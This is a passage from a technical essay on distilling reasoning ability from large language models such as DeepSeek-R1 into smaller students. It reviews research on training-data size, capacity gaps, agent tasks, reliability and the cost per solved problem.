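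Two other groups got similar results with the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) fine-tuned it on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. They then made the model think longer by suppressing the end of its thinking section and adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to finish. This raised the score to 56.7%, or two more problems out of thirty. Ye, Huang and colleagues (*LIMO*, 2025) reached 57.1% with 817 examples, whereas earlier fine-tuning with about a hundred times as much data had reached 6.5%.

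Ye and colleagues explain this with their Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis. They propose that modern pretraining includes so much mathematics that models already have the knowledge they need, and a few well-made demonstrations of extended reasoning are enough to get them to use it. On this view, the number of examples needed depends on how complete the model's knowledge is, not on how hard the problems are.

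Hu and colleagues' measurements give this some support. The base model's score ranged from 4.7% to 16.8% depending on the prompt alone, and with eight tries at each problem it solved 46.9% of them at least once. Its answers averaged about 1,100 tokens, compared with 14,000 after distillation. The distilled model often used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which are common in R1's traces and almost absent from the base model's answers. When the researchers blocked those words, the distilled model's score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%. It still changed its approach and questioned earlier steps, though less often and sometimes in Chinese, so it had evidently learned these behaviors as well as the words.

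Abilities the base model already had can explain only so much of the distilled model's performance. On HMMT, a harder contest, the base model solved 10.0% of problems at least once in eight tries, while the distilled model solved 34.6% in one. The distilled model wrote about 17 times as many tokens per attempt, so one of its attempts used about twice as much text as eight from the base model. The extra text may account for some of the difference, but the distilled model has still gained an ability to use long attempts productively, which the base model did not show in eight short ones.

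Selecting such a small training set can also take a good deal of work. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and used several strong models, including R1 and DeepSeek's 32-billion student, to find the hardest. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,000 problems, removed those that either of two Qwen models could solve, and chose 1,000 from across 50 subject areas. Choosing 1,000 at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered AIME scores by about 30 points on average, while training on all 59,000 was little better than training on the selected 1,000. Hu and colleagues needed no such selection, perhaps because AIME problems are already hard and on the right subject.

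Guha and colleagues ran over 1,000 controlled experiments, most of them with 31,600 examples, to find the best way to build a training set. They found that the scores of seven-billion-parameter students kept rising with the amount of data, from 316 examples upward. Their final set had 1.2 million examples, made by collecting 16 answers to each of about 75,000 questions. The student trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025. Both scores are well above those of DeepSeek's student of the same size, and the 2024 score is close to that of DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student.

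Earlier models in the same line of work scored 14.3% with 17,000 examples, 29.3% with 114,000 and 60.7% with a million. The gains look closer to logarithmic than linear in the number of examples. The recipe also changed from one model to the next, so the sequence doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. The last step, from 60.7% to 69.0%, used only a fifth more data.

One change in that step was to replace R1 with Alibaba's QwQ-32B as the teacher. In the controlled experiments, this raised average scores by 1.9 points when the training data was programming and 2.6 when it was mathematics, even though R1 itself scored higher than QwQ-32B on most of the target benchmarks. Someone buying reasoning traces therefore can't rely on leaderboard rank alone to choose the model.

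Removing wrong answers did not help either. Guha and colleagues tried several filters, and none did clearly better than using every response. On the mathematics set, checking answers with a GPT model gave a slightly lower average than choosing the same number at random. In Muennighoff and colleagues' set of 1,000 traces, only 53.6% were correct. The first premise of the affordability argument is that someone can pick out the teacher's good outputs. These results suggest that this premise may be less demanding than it sounds, at least for hard problems where a failed attempt still contains useful reasoning. However, these teachers were right more often than not, so the results do not show that a student could learn from a teacher that usually fails.

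### How both results can hold

The small-data and large-data results are compatible if fine-tuning does two things. It teaches a model to use what it already knows, by working at length, checking its steps and abandoning approaches that aren't working. A few hundred traces can be enough for this if the model learned the mathematics in pretraining. Fine-tuning can also add facts and methods that the model lacks or applies unreliably, which takes many examples because each one teaches only a few of them.

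This would explain why a 32-billion-parameter model gets most of its gain from the first thousand examples, while a seven-billion-parameter model, which has less to draw on, keeps improving up to a million. It also fits *NaturalThoughts* (2025), in which scores on tasks that need both knowledge and reasoning were still rising at 500,000 examples, even with randomly chosen examples. The comparison is rough because the studies also differ in their teachers, problems and scoring.

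If the explanation is right, the low price of distillation depends heavily on the base model. Hu and colleagues needed only a few hours of training because Alibaba had already paid to pretrain a 32-billion-parameter model on a lot of mathematics. A student would need far more of the teacher's output to learn an ability that pretraining had barely covered, and the 920-example result would be a poor guide to the cost.

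### Small models since R1

Researchers in late 2026 still use the R1 students to test training methods, but smaller models have since matched or overtaken them. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scores 62.1% on AIME 2024, ahead of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 scores 72.5%, level with the 32-billion-parameter student, while using only about three billion of its parameters per token. Both Qwen models date from July 2025, half a year after R1. Alibaba made their original versions by distillation, though later training may account for part of the revised versions' scores.

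Results on the 2026 contest are a better guide to how well small models can solve new problems. The four-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 55.0% on it, about the same as DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter student scored on the 2024 contest. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports 67.4% for an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, which solved 90% of the problems at least once in 48 attempts.

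## Which abilities the smaller model keeps

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the smallest of DeepSeek's R1 students scored 83.9% and GPT-4o scored 74.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, the student scored only 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%. Guessing would earn about 25%. *DeepSeek-R1* gives both scores for every student:

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
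|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| 1.5 billion (Qwen) | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| 7 billion (Qwen) | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 8 billion (Llama) | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| 14 billion (Qwen) | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 32 billion (Qwen) | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 70 billion (Llama) | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |

The smallest student trails R1 by 13 points in mathematics and 38 in science. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds less than two points in mathematics and 16 in science. Part of the contrast arises because MATH-500 leaves little room for improvement above 93%, and part because nearly all the reasoning traces in the training data covered mathematics and programming. Science questions also depend more on facts, such as melting points, that a model cannot work out by reasoning if it never learned them.

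The smaller model might acquire a way of reasoning, factual knowledge, or reliability on unfamiliar tasks, and it can acquire one without the others. Most paid work needs all three, but contest scores mostly measure reasoning.

### The imitators of 2023

Early attempts at imitation transferred much less. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' outputs as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the same training lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, from 20% to 15%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

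The models trained to imitate ChatGPT mainly learned its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% after imitation training. Imitating one narrow skill worked better. Training on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark to 27%.

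Gudibande and colleagues concluded that closing the gap would take either far more imitation data or better base models. Later developers had both. DeepSeek's training set was nearly 30 times as large, and its students started from models already trained on a great deal of mathematics. The new data also contained worked reasoning instead of finished answers, and a program checked the results, so answers got no credit for sounding confident. The science scores above suggest that the 2023 finding has held up better for facts than for mathematics.

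### Separating reasoning from knowledge

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the two effects separately. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model for DeepSeek's smallest student, with three improved versions, including one trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and DeepSeek's student.

Kim and colleagues trained the remaining version, a "reasoning-only" student, themselves. They had the base model attempt each of 7,500 problems 256 times and dropped the problems it never solved. QwQ-32B then wrote solutions to the rest, and they fine-tuned the base model on up to four correct solutions per problem. Because the base model had already solved each of these problems at least once, the researchers reasoned that the solutions would teach it a better way of working but no new mathematics.

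They measured accuracy on a single attempt and also the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, then:

chance of solving it at least once in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with only a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually solve it at least once in 256 attempts, so measuring success within 256 attempts shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all.

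Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on MATH-500 from about 61% to 74%, but the share of problems solved at least once stayed at 97%. The reasoning-only student's accuracy rose to 68%. On AIME 2025, this student beat the base model when both had only a few attempts, but the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. DeepSeek's student stayed ahead at every number of attempts, solving 70.0% of the problems at least once (21 problems), compared with 56.7% (17) for the base model. The base model solved no more problems when its attempts were doubled to 512.

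Reasoning-only training hurt performance most on the hardest problems. The base model had solved 18 of the MATH-500 problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. The reasoning-only student never solved seven of these, while DeepSeek's student never solved two. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation lets a model solve new problems only when it adds knowledge, and that reasoning patterns alone make the model more accurate on problems it could already solve.

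The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. DeepSeek's student learned from about 800,000 examples written by R1, while the reasoning-only student learned from at most 30,000 written by a different teacher. Either the teacher or the number of examples could explain the result. A cleaner test would keep both the same and vary only whether the base model could already solve the problems. Still, the conclusion fits the large gains that other researchers got from about a thousand traces. If it is right, quick and cheap distillation mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve.

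### The capacity gap

A stronger teacher or a longer explanation can also be worse for a small student, an effect that researchers call the capacity gap. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned students of different sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 problems. One set of solutions had long chains of thought and the other had short ones. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

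| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces | Short traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |

Llama students began to learn more from long traces than from short ones in the same range, between three and eight billion parameters. Teacher size had a weaker effect. A student with half a billion parameters learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one, but the difference disappeared for a 3-billion-parameter student. Training on a mixture of one long trace to four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites later work in which small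 students got sharply worse after training on even a small amount of long-trace data.

DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student still learned from very long traces, but it had about a hundred times as many examples and a base model specialised in mathematics. Li, Yue and colleagues found a much smaller gap in such models, and suspect that small students struggle because they usually know less about the subject.

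In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reran these experiments and also compared each student with the same model before distillation, which the original study had not done. Distillation had made the student worse in most cases, so the original comparison mainly showed which kind of trace did less harm. The original study had also used only the problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of a strong teacher's main advantages.

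Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and kept every correct answer from each teacher. Long traces produced worse results for the smallest students on only two of the ten tasks where distillation helped. When the teachers differed in size instead, signs of a capacity gap appeared on eight of eleven tasks. But where one teacher was much better at the task, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's, mainly because it supplied more correct examples. These results come mostly from single runs on small test sets, but they suggest that a buyer should usually prefer the much stronger teacher, after first checking that distillation helps at all.

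### When distilling beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found a capacity gap in pretraining too. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on web text, with each student learning to match its teacher's probabilities for the next token. A formula predicted the students' cross-entropy loss on the text to within about 1%:

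student's loss = Lₜ + penalty

penalty = Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

Here Lₜ is the teacher's loss, and L₀ is the loss the same student would have reached through ordinary training. The student has N parameters and trains on D tokens. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments.

The student's loss equals its teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The last bracket reduces the penalty for a larger student or one with more training data. The rest of the expression increases it as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. If, to use invented numbers, a better teacher lowered Lₜ from 2.20 to 2.10 but raised the penalty from 0.20 to 0.35, the student's loss would rise from 2.40 to 2.45. The ratio of Lₜ to L₀ determines where the penalty's growth changes, so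 the gap depends on how well each model learns and not just on its size.

Distillation beats ordinary pretraining only when the student's training budget is below a threshold, which is higher for larger students, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always matches distillation. A developer who wants only one small model and has no teacher should train it directly.

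The compute needed to run the teacher also matters. By the usual estimates, training a one-billion-parameter student takes six billion operations per token, and running a ten-billion-parameter teacher on the same token takes another 20 billion. Training without a teacher could use more than four times as much text for the same compute, unless the developer can reuse the teacher's stored probabilities.

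The formula applies to pretraining on web text and does not directly cover reasoning traces. Ordinary text is plentiful, but long, correct chains of thought are scarce until a model writes them, so the realistic alternative to distillation for a small reasoning model is reinforcement learning. Distillation still needs a teacher model that someone has already paid for.

### Long tasks with tools

Skill at mathematics transfers poorly to the work of an AI agent, which acts in many steps, for example by running commands and reading their output before it decides what to do next. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model that solves about 75% of AIME 2025. The model completed 7% of tasks on AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday applications for a user, and 3% on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes reported bugs in real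 software.

They then fine-tuned this model and a 32-billion-parameter one on records of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna working as an agent. AppWorld groups its tasks in threes, and the middle column shows the number of groups in which the agent completed all three tasks.

| Model | AppWorld tasks | AppWorld, all three in a group | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, before | 7.3% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
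| 4 billion, after | 48.2% | 31.0% | 27.8% |
| 32 billion, before | 11.5% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| 32 billion, after | 59.1% | 33.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.3% | 82.1% | 88.2% |

The improvement is large, but the students remain far behind their teacher. The best student completes two-thirds as many AppWorld tasks as the teacher and fixes 40% as many software faults on SWE-bench. Some of the SWE-bench shortfall comes from a limit on text length, which more than a third of the students' attempts reached. The agent training did little harm to mathematical ability. In a similar run with an open teacher, the smaller student's AIME score fell by about a point.

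Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, compared four teacher models on command-line tasks. All four had solved the same training tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 on the test, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (69.4% against 39.3%), but a 32-billion-parameter student scored lower when trained on Claude's records than on DeepSeek's (15.5% against 20.6%). More data from the same pipeline brought a student of this size to 24.3%, about seven times its starting score.

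Yang and colleagues think the difference comes from how openly the teacher checks its work. DeepSeek-V3.2 inspected files and results more often, while Claude solved the tasks in about half as many turns and left less for a student to copy. When they hid turns with relevant inspections from the student, its score fell from 20.6% to 17.2%. Hiding the same number of turns at random lowered it to 19.1%, so the inspections explain only part of the difference between the teachers. Kajitsuka and colleagues' objection also applies here, because Yang and colleagues kept only tasks that every teacher had solved. In practice, Claude could have supplied examples of harder tasks.

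Failed attempts were surprisingly useful as training data. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 2,500 of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures scored 16.1%, slightly more than the student trained on 8,100 of Claude's successes. An 8-billion-parameter student scored only 3.5%, so a student may need to be fairly capable to learn good working habits from failed attempts.

### Getting it right every time

A model used for work needs to succeed at the same task repeatedly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% on all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 solved 48% on all 20.

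A single-attempt score can hide this difference. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of succeeding k times in a row is pᵏ. A model with a 90% chance on every task would solve only 12% of them on all 20 of 20 attempts. A model that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest would have a lower single-attempt score, but it would solve five times as many tasks on all 20 attempts.

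*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks that involve calling other software, with five attempts at each task. The share of tasks solved at least once differed by seven percentage points between the best and worst models, while the share solved all five times differed by 44. GPT-5.4 mini solved 68.5% of tasks on an average attempt but 42.2% on all five. For the strongest models, that drop was between two and four points.

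These benchmarks compare models by size or price and do not establish which were distilled, so they are indirect evidence about distillation. Larger models can also be inconsistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger relative of Luna, solved only 22% of the business tasks on every attempt. But Sol was more consistent than Luna in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which had agents diagnose the causes of software failures. Replacing Luna with Sol cut the share of cases solved on only some runs from about a third to 7–8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only two to seven percentage points.

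How much a loss of consistency matters depends on the work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that consistency is essential for an agent in an automated software pipeline but can be a drawback in brainstorming. If a program can check the result, a cheap model can try again, but an agent that sends payments or deletes records may not get a second attempt. For that kind of work, a student that keeps most of its teacher's average score may still have lost most of the consistency the buyer wanted.

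Length alone may reduce success less than multiplying the success rates of the separate subtasks would predict. Wan and colleagues tested sequences of up to 20 subtasks and found that models completed 74% of the longest ones, after excluding two sets that no model could pass, compared with a predicted 41%. Part of the difference arises because the grader did not recheck every step, but models that could handle the start of a sequence also tended to handle the rest.

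### What further training can recover

These losses are not necessarily permanent. Many of the students above had weak base models or no training beyond imitation. A better base model helps at every stage. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters roughly doubled the best student's score. A larger student reduces the savings, but newer base models have also improved without getting larger.

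The gains from on-policy distillation can extend beyond the subject of the training problems. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students only on English mathematics problems. When the teacher was built from the same base model, the students came close to its level on programming, Chinese mathematics and longer problems made by joining several together. Problems the teacher could not solve were as useful for training as those it always solved.

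A stronger teacher built on a different base model was much less effective and gave the 7-billion-parameter student almost no improvement on the longer problems. The successful teachers were mostly versions of the student with extra reinforcement learning. The experiments therefore show that new skills can transfer widely within a model family, but not that a small model can learn everything a large one has learned.

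Imitation alone may also leave a student weak on altered versions of familiar questions. *Probing to Refine* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a distilled model that can work out 5 − 2 = 3 but fails when given the 2 and the 3 and asked for the 5. In the paper's tests, students lost more accuracy on altered questions than their teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the comparison favors the teacher because it wrote those questions. Training a seven-billion-parameter student to answer follow-up questions about its reasoning, and then adding reinforcement learning, gave results 6% better on average than the best earlier distillation methods. That gain comes from the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

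Li, Kong and colleagues improved the smallest R1 student's poor science score by training it with a teacher of the same size and origin whose reinforcement learning had included science. The student's GPQA score rose well above its starting point, even when it was trained only on mathematics problems. Another teacher of that size, trained mainly for mathematics, was worse at science than the student and lowered the student's score below its starting point.

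## What a distilled model costs per solved task

A student that solves fewer problems than its teacher can still be the better buy if its attempts are cheap enough to repeat. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, compare models by dividing the expected cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. When the buyer pays for generated text, this measure becomes:

cost per solved task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

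Distillation can lower the price per token by transferring an ability to a model that does less computation per token. It can also lower the number of tokens used by teaching a model to reach its answers sooner. A student model can achieve either saving without the other.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) isolates the effect of length by running a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with its thinking switched on and then off. The model scored 77.1% with thinking on and 53.0% with it off, writing 8,728 and 1,943 tokens per answer, respectively. A correct answer therefore took about 11,300 tokens with thinking and 3,700 without. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts thinking's median share of inference cost at 94.7% for reasoning models in general.

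The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that someone can tell when one has succeeded. An average over a benchmark can also mislead, because a model may be unable to solve some problems at any price. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate the cost of each problem separately, and assume the buyer hires a human expert whenever that is cheaper than using the model. On two-digit addition, a Llama model with eight billion parameters was about 400 times cheaper than OpenAI's o1. On AIME 2024, o1 was cheaper, at an average of $2.85 per problem compared with $15.33 for the Llama model, presumably because the expert had to solve most of the problems when the small model was used.

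When nobody can check a model's answers, a buyer can generate several for each problem and use the most common one, but Erol and colleagues found that such methods rarely justify their cost. By DeepSeek's figures, using the most common of 64 answers from its smallest distilled model makes each solved AIME problem 35 times as expensive as using a single answer.

### What R1's students save per token

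R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes R1's base model. Most of its layers contain 257 separate blocks of parameters, called experts. One expert processes every token, and a routing step picks a few of the other 256. The students are "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, so their running costs are much closer to R1's than their sizes suggest.

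| Model | Parameters used per token | Arithmetic per token, relative to R1 | AIME 2024 | Arithmetic per solved problem, relative to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 4% | 28.9% | 11% |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 19% | 55.5% | 27% |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 22% | 50.4% | 34% |
| 14 billion | 14 billion | 38% | 69.7% | 43% |
| 32 billion | 32 billion | 86% | 72.6% | 95% |
| 70 billion | 70 billion | 189% | 70.0% | 216% |
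| R1 | 37 billion | 100% | 79.8% | 100% |

The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that every model generates the same number of tokens per attempt. On that assumption, the 32-billion-parameter student needs almost as much arithmetic per solved problem as its teacher, and the largest student needs more than twice as much.

The 32-billion-parameter student does save memory. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) puts the base model at 1,250 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. At the same precision, the student needs about 60 gigabytes. DeepSeek concedes in the V3 report that its recommended installation could burden small teams. The smaller memory requirement may determine whether a company with a few hundred users can run the model at all. A provider that keeps a large installation busy around the clock has much less to gain.

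A model's tokens are not cheaper just because it was distilled. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) lists a hosted price of $0.20 per million output tokens for both DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter distilled model and an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The price for a smaller, three-billion-parameter Llama model is $0.10.

### When distillation pays for itself

*DeepSeek-R1* reports the project's costs at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000, which is a little over a cent for each example that DeepSeek kept. Reinforcement learning took 142,000 hours, or $284,000. This includes 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned by reinforcement learning alone and supplied some of R1's first examples. Training V3 had already cost $5.576 million at the same rate, not counting earlier research and trial runs.

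The bill doesn't include training the students, but we can estimate that cost using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Assuming DeepSeek made three passes over the 4.3 billion tokens, at the speed its GPUs reached when pretraining V3, the seven-billion-parameter student would take about 440 GPU hours ($900) and the 32-billion-parameter one about 2,000 ($4,000). A less efficient run might cost twice as much, which would hardly change the results below.

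To turn these sums into a number of tasks, suppose that each attempt takes 10,000 tokens and that the price per token is proportional to the parameters in use. If the seven-billion-parameter student costs $0.20 per million tokens, R1 would cost $1.06. A solved AIME problem then costs 1.32 cents with R1 and 0.36 cents with the student. Dividing the one-off cost by the difference gives the number of solved problems at which distillation breaks even:

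| Student | Cost per solved problem | Counting data and student training | Adding the teacher's reinforcement learning | Adding the teacher's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.15 cents | 0.9 million | 25 million | 500 million |
| 7 billion | 0.36 cents | 1.1 million | 31 million | 610 million |
| 14 billion | 0.57 cents | 1.6 million | 39 million | 780 million |
| 32 billion | 1.26 cents | 21 million | 460 million | 9 billion |
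| 70 billion | 2.86 cents | never | never | never |

If attempts are half as long, every number doubles. The row for the 32-billion-parameter student could easily change, because it depends on a difference of less than a tenth of a cent.

Which column applies depends on who is deciding. A company using the already published R1 can ignore what the teacher cost. DeepSeek needed the same examples to fine-tune R1, so the seven-billion-parameter student added only $900 in training costs, which DeepSeek would recover after about 90,000 solved problems. A laboratory that built a teacher solely to make students would have to recover everything in the last column. Even 610 million problems is few for a popular product, which may give tens of billions of answers.

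All three columns leave out the cost of pretraining the student, which Meta paid for the 70-billion-parameter student and Alibaba paid for the others. According to the V3 report, the training text for Qwen2.5 contained 18 trillion tokens. If the seven-billion-parameter model was trained on all of it, its pretraining took about 1,400 times as much compute as its distillation and would have cost about $1.2 million at DeepSeek's rates.

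The table also leaves out the cost of checking answers. That cost is nearly zero when a program does the checking, but a person has to be paid for every attempt they check, including the failures. With the prices above, R1 becomes cheaper per solved problem than the seven-billion-parameter student once a check costs more than about 1.8 cents, which is half a second's pay for a software engineer who earns $120 an hour. If each check takes the engineer a minute, a solved problem costs $2.52 with R1 and $3.61 with the student. The third premise of the affordability argument, that the student costs less per solved task, is therefore fairly safe when a program can check the work, but when people must check it, the premise holds only if the student is almost as accurate as its teacher.

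### Students that write too much

The assumption of equal length is roughly right for easy problems. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested R1 and its six students on arithmetic, logic and everyday judgments of cause and effect. Overall, the students used about as many thinking tokens as R1. But they used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models, while average accuracy rose only from 85.7% to 90.0%. For such easy work, a buyer would usually do better with the ordinary model.

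R1 tended to write more on problems that took people longer, and the students did so less consistently. The average correlation between token counts and human response times was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the ordinary models and 0.34 for the students. Hu, Peng and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning gives pivotal steps and empty phrases the same weight, so a student learns to imitate the length of its teacher's reasoning but not when that length is useful. They describe the 2.44 as a fixed multiplier that applies at any difficulty, but it comes from a line fitted to six pairs of models, which is too few to establish a law.

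On harder mathematics, output length increases more, but the extra text also helps more. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek's smallest student with an instruction-tuned Qwen mathematics model that does not write long reasoning traces. On AIME 2024, the student averaged 14,195 tokens per attempt, about 13 times the Qwen model's 1,057. It solved 46.0% of the problems at least once in three attempts, about twice the Qwen model's 22.7%. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, the student wrote more but solved fewer problems (79.4% against 84.3%).

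How much longer answers become also depends on the subject. DeepSeek tested the effect of reasoning data on V2.5, the model before V3. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, but the answers became twice as long, so each correct one took 76% more tokens. On programming problems, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 37.4% with little change in length, so tokens per correct answer fell by 9%. DeepSeek says it then chose its settings for V3 to balance accuracy against length.

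A small model can generate so many tokens that it costs more to run than a large one. In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 mathematics, programming and science problems on which models' answers varied most in length. In the 2026 version, Qwen3.5-9B got 21.5% right and averaged 116,200 tokens per answer. The largest model in the family, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, got 67.5% right and averaged 26,200. If each token takes about two operations per active parameter, the small model used over seven times as much computation per correct answer.

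That is close to a worst case, because Du and colleagues chose the problems to expose differences in length and had the models always write the most probable next token, which tends to prolong any repetition. They also compared models of different sizes, so the comparison does not measure what distillation contributed.

The same benchmark shows that a low price per token can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from a family that uses on-policy distillation, scored 82.5% at its highest effort setting, and GPT-5.4 scored 82.0% at medium effort. DeepSeek's tokens were about 53 times cheaper, but its model generated 26 times as many. Each correct answer therefore cost 2.8 cents with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 5.8 cents with GPT-5.4, only about a twofold difference. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost more than GPT-5.4 for the whole test and was slightly less accurate. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) credits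 Chen and colleagues' *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026) with establishing that the listed prices of reasoning models don't match what they actually cost to use.

Size alone does not seem to determine how much a distilled model writes. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five of the R1 students on simple tasks of adjustable length, such as adding a list of numbers. Among correct answers, the number of tokens grew with the length of the list but did not vary systematically with model size, perhaps because the students all learned from the same traces. This comparison leaves out failed attempts, which a buyer still pays for. In OckBench, problems that models rarely solved often drew very long answers, so long failed attempts may explain much of the gap between the two Qwen models.

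If correct answers take equally many tokens, the cheapest choice is the smallest model that can reliably do the task. Reliability falls off quickly, though. Laber and colleagues found that the chance of a correct sum declines exponentially with the length of the list. Leaving out the upper and lower limits of their fitted curve:

chance of success ≈ e^(−n/ν)

Here n is how many numbers the model must add, and ν measures the model's ability. ν was about 26 for the 1.5-billion-parameter student and 364 for the 70-billion-parameter one. With ten numbers to add, the small student succeeds about two-thirds of the time and uses about one thirty-third as much computation per correct sum as the large one, assuming failed attempts are as long as successful ones. At around 110 numbers, the two use the same amount. At 150, the small student succeeds about once in 300 attempts and uses four times as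 much. A small student can therefore save a company money on most of its work but cost more than a larger one on the hardest tasks.

Further training can remove some of the excess. Du and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, with a length penalty adjusted for difficulty, to DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter student. On OckBench's mathematics problems, the average answer fell from 41,415 tokens to 23,671, while accuracy rose from 14.5% to 15.5%. At $0.20 per million tokens, the cost of a correct answer fell from 5.7 cents to 3.1. They also averaged the parameters of a thinking and a non-thinking version of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, with weights of 60% and 40%. This required no training and cut the thinking version's output by more than half, while accuracy fell from 22.0% to 20.0%.

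Shim and colleagues tested several length-cutting methods on the smallest R1 student. ThinkPrune, which lowers the length limit in stages during reinforcement learning, cut the tokens per AIME 2024 problem by 56% and left the score at 46.0%. LC-R1 cut them by 44% but lost ten points. The researchers' own method, which rewards correct answers for being short, especially on easy problems, raised the score to 56.0% with 28% fewer tokens. DeepScaleR, which they class as a standard reasoning model rather than a length-cutting one, scored 58.0% with 40% fewer tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore removed much of the student's excess length on AIME, but on grade-school problems DeepScaleR more than doubled the length of the student's answers.

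### Moving the thinking into the parameters

A more ambitious aim is to train a model to give the answer that long thinking would have produced, without writing out the thinking. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to work that predates today's reasoning models. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), Snell, Klein and Zhong collected a model's answers to prompts that contained extra material, then trained the same model to give those answers without it. Deng and colleagues applied similar ideas to chains of thought in 2023 and 2024. These methods could usually match the accuracy of written reasoning on problems like those in training, but the researchers did not establish whether the gains carried over to other problems.

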